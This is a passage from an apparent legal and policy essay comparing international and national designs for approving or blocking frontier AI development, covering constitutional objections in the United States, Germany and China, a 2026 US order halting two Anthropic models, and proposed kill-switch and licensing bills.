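In the last design, members build a joint data center, and its managers decide which projects may use it. This needs no licensing authority because the managers refuse projects as operators of the machines, much as an observatory turns down requests for telescope time. Belfield describes a public-private partnership led by the United States with its allies, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of five phases. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare an international monopoly on advanced AI with agreements based on non-proliferation or verification, and conclude that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible.

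A shared facility raises few constitutional problems as long as companies may also train elsewhere. If national law bans all other large training runs, the facility's refusal has the same effect as a denied license. An American court might still see no delegation, because Congress itself would have imposed the ban. A German court would probably ask why a company could not appeal a refusal by the only body able to permit its work. A Chinese company would need permission under data law to send patient records to a facility abroad.

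### The designs compared

| Design | Who signs the binding refusal | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct international approval | Treaty body or foreign inspector | Serious doubt, because an official outside the president's control uses federal power | Serious doubt without stated grounds and an appeal | No clear legal bar, but a strong sovereignty objection |
| International ceiling | National authority | Little doubt if Congress accepts the number or a formula | Little doubt if parliament controls later changes | Little doubt |
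| Two keys | Whichever side refuses | Serious doubt when the foreign side refuses | The same doubts as direct approval | Sovereignty objection, softened by equal rights over American companies |
| National authority bound to follow | National authority, without a choice | Serious doubt, because the adviser controls the result | Some doubt, because it may be a transfer and review may be empty | Little doubt, because Beijing keeps formal control |
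| National authority must only consider | National authority | Little doubt | Little doubt | Little doubt |
| Country certification | National authority | Little doubt | Little doubt for the company, though the EU may have to join | Political objection to outsiders judging Chinese regulators |
| Shared facility | The facility's managers | Little doubt, with more if it is the only lawful route | Serious doubt about appeals if it is the only lawful route | Data rules, and a dispute over location |

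### American officials with power to stop a model

National approval requires an official with legal power to refuse it, and the United States did not clearly have one in 2026. The government used another law instead. On June 12, the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a license to provide two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide. Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30.

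Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary, and the order followed within about a day. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the argument of the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who considers export control law a plausible basis for the order. But lawyers disagree about whether a foreigner who uses a model on an American server receives an export.

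Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing partly from the major questions doctrine that no statute authorized the order. Such a lawsuit is harder because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary rules on court review. The order had several faults that would trouble a court if it found them in an inspector's refusal, including missing reasons and limited review. But it was constitutionally safer in one respect, because the president could have dismissed the official who signed it.

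Several bills would give federal officials clearer powers. In July, Representative Ted Lieu proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators were working on a power to block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would create a cabinet-level agency, pause advanced development until the agency had a working review process, and make international agreements against superintelligence a goal of American policy.

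*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three leading proposals as of early December, each of which would create a regulator within the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. It would also let officials limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models," which could include computation. Its sponsors describe the emergency power as "targeted" and promise due process (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The revised FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the three, would set no binding federal safety standards.

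The July version of the FRONTIER Act had the most detailed emergency procedure. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

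That version also required the largest developers to hire independent verification organizations. If such an organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it had 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who would consider an order. A treaty could likewise have its technical body report such risks and leave the decision to an American official.

These bills would not be enough to carry out the draft agreement. The July bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, two hundred times as many as the cancer model used. Emergency orders that expire after 90 days also do not suit a moratorium that might last decades. Congress would need to add a permanent licensing power with a much lower threshold.

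### What national approval costs

National regulators differ in expertise and funding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, had about 30 staff in July 2026 and had received about $30 million since 2024. Rasser puts that at roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. An article on the national security law website Lawfare warns that a technically weak licensing agency could leave critical gaps. If one member's regulator misses a danger that another would have caught, a company can take its project to the weaker regulator.

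Leniency toward home companies is harder to fix, because a capable regulator can still be lenient. The Commerce Department promotes American business, and Chinese ministries have similar duties. The June order shows that a national official can also be too harsh on a home company, possibly at a rival's prompting. Anthropic had argued with the Pentagon that spring over limits on military use of its models, and some observers would call the order retaliation.

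The order also weakens the common complaint that national approval is slow, because an American department stopped two models within about a day of receiving the warning. National officials who are willing to use a standing emergency power can therefore stop a model as fast as an international pause order would. Ordinary licensing is slower. Rasser proposes a 30-day review before release, and a 72-hour review in emergencies. Even the 72-hour review would last for nearly half of a week-long training run, so a national authority would need power to pause the run during the review.

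A treaty can leave the final decision with national authorities and still let other members check how they make it. It could require each authority to publish its reasons, or to share them confidentially with other members when the code is dangerous. Members could then compare approvals and see whether a regulator applied a looser standard to its own country's companies. International staff could attend inspections and report what they saw. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on frontier AI development can be verified, reported and independently audited. Such audits would also work for national permits.

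A waiting period would help keep national authorities from being too lenient. EU governments already have to send draft product rules to the Commission and wait, usually for three months, before adopting them. An AI permit could similarly take effect only after 30 days, so that other members could examine it and object before the model was finished. The national authority would still decide.

Mutual recognition would save companies from repeated tests. Rasser wants the United States and its allies to accept one another's security evaluations first and to agree on common test standards later. He suggests starting from an existing network of ten governments that measure and evaluate AI. The plan leaves out China, so it would not address the mistrust between Washington and Beijing that makes an inspection system necessary.

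Drafters could also put the details of inspection in a separate agreement with each country. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left such details to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United States' agreement lets it keep inspectors out of facilities with direct national security significance. Under an AI treaty, the agreement with the United States could likewise require an American official to sign any refusal of an American license, and the agreement with Germany could give German companies a right of appeal.

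### Whether constitutions explain the choice

Three cases suggest that constitutions are not the main reason for national approval, and that governments would usually keep the final decision even if their constitutions let them give it away. The Dutch constitution expressly allows treaties to confer legislative, executive and judicial powers on international institutions, and the British Parliament can pass almost any statute. Yet both countries joined a chemical weapons treaty that leaves permits to governments, and Britain licenses the most dangerous chemicals through its own ministers. China has no court that could strike down a treaty, but its government is among the most insistent on sovereignty.

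In June 1946, the United States proposed the opposite when its delegate, Bernard Baruch, asked the United Nations to create an authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work and license the rest. Congress allowed for such an agreement in that year's Atomic Energy Act. Any provision of the Act that conflicted with a later international arrangement approved by Congress or the Senate would lose its force. The Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. No court considered whether the authority could have licensed an American laboratory, so the episode is evidence about politics more than constitutional law. It shows that fear of nuclear war could persuade Washington to offer far more than it would accept over AI today.

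Secrecy is now a reason not to let foreign inspectors examine American models. The June order restricted foreigners' access to a finished model, and a Chinese inspector would see the code and data behind an unfinished one. On the government's theory, the Commerce Department could require an American company to get a license before showing them to the inspector. By October, the administration had an unpublished framework that worked in practice like a licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) asked whether it allowed companies to share models with other foreign governments.

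Mistrust is a less clear reason for national approval, because it makes a government unwilling to let a rival judge its companies but eager to judge the rival's. The draft agreement settles this by giving Washington and Beijing equal power over each other, evidently on the assumption that each would accept the other's veto in exchange for its own. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, is more doubtful about outside decisions. He considers a council of experts that would decide when a limit could safely be relaxed. His warning, which does not depend on any constitution, is that governments might disagree with the council's view of the risk, and would then see the council as a limit on their sovereignty and be less likely to join.

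A government could meet several recent appeals for international action on AI and still make every licensing decision itself. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the organization that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, cite nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that countries have governed together. Both comparisons leave licensing with governments. The IAEA inspects nuclear material but does not license reactors, and the World Health Organization cannot close a laboratory. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton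 2026) calls for urgent international legal work on regulation.

Constitutional law has affected the form of agreements that governments already wanted more than it has affected whether they joined. The United States joined both the chemical weapons agreement and the trade agreement despite constitutional objections to the inspectors and the panels, but those objections led Congress to give American officials a role.

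Enough votes would also remove some of the limits. A clear statute and a two-thirds vote in the Senate would answer several of the American objections, but neither would cure an invalid appointment, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court refused to let an agreement with Britain justify the military trial of an American civilian who had killed her husband at an air base there. The United States might therefore need to amend its Constitution to give a Chinese inspector the final say. An amendment requires two thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. Germany could remove many doubts with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In China, the leadership's consent would normally be enough.

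These votes are most likely to be available after a disaster. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress toward global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. A frightened Senate might accept foreign inspectors whom it would reject today. But amending the Constitution usually takes months or years, while a ministry with emergency powers can act the same day. Governments in a hurry would therefore have a reason to start with national orders, even if they intended to create an international authority later.
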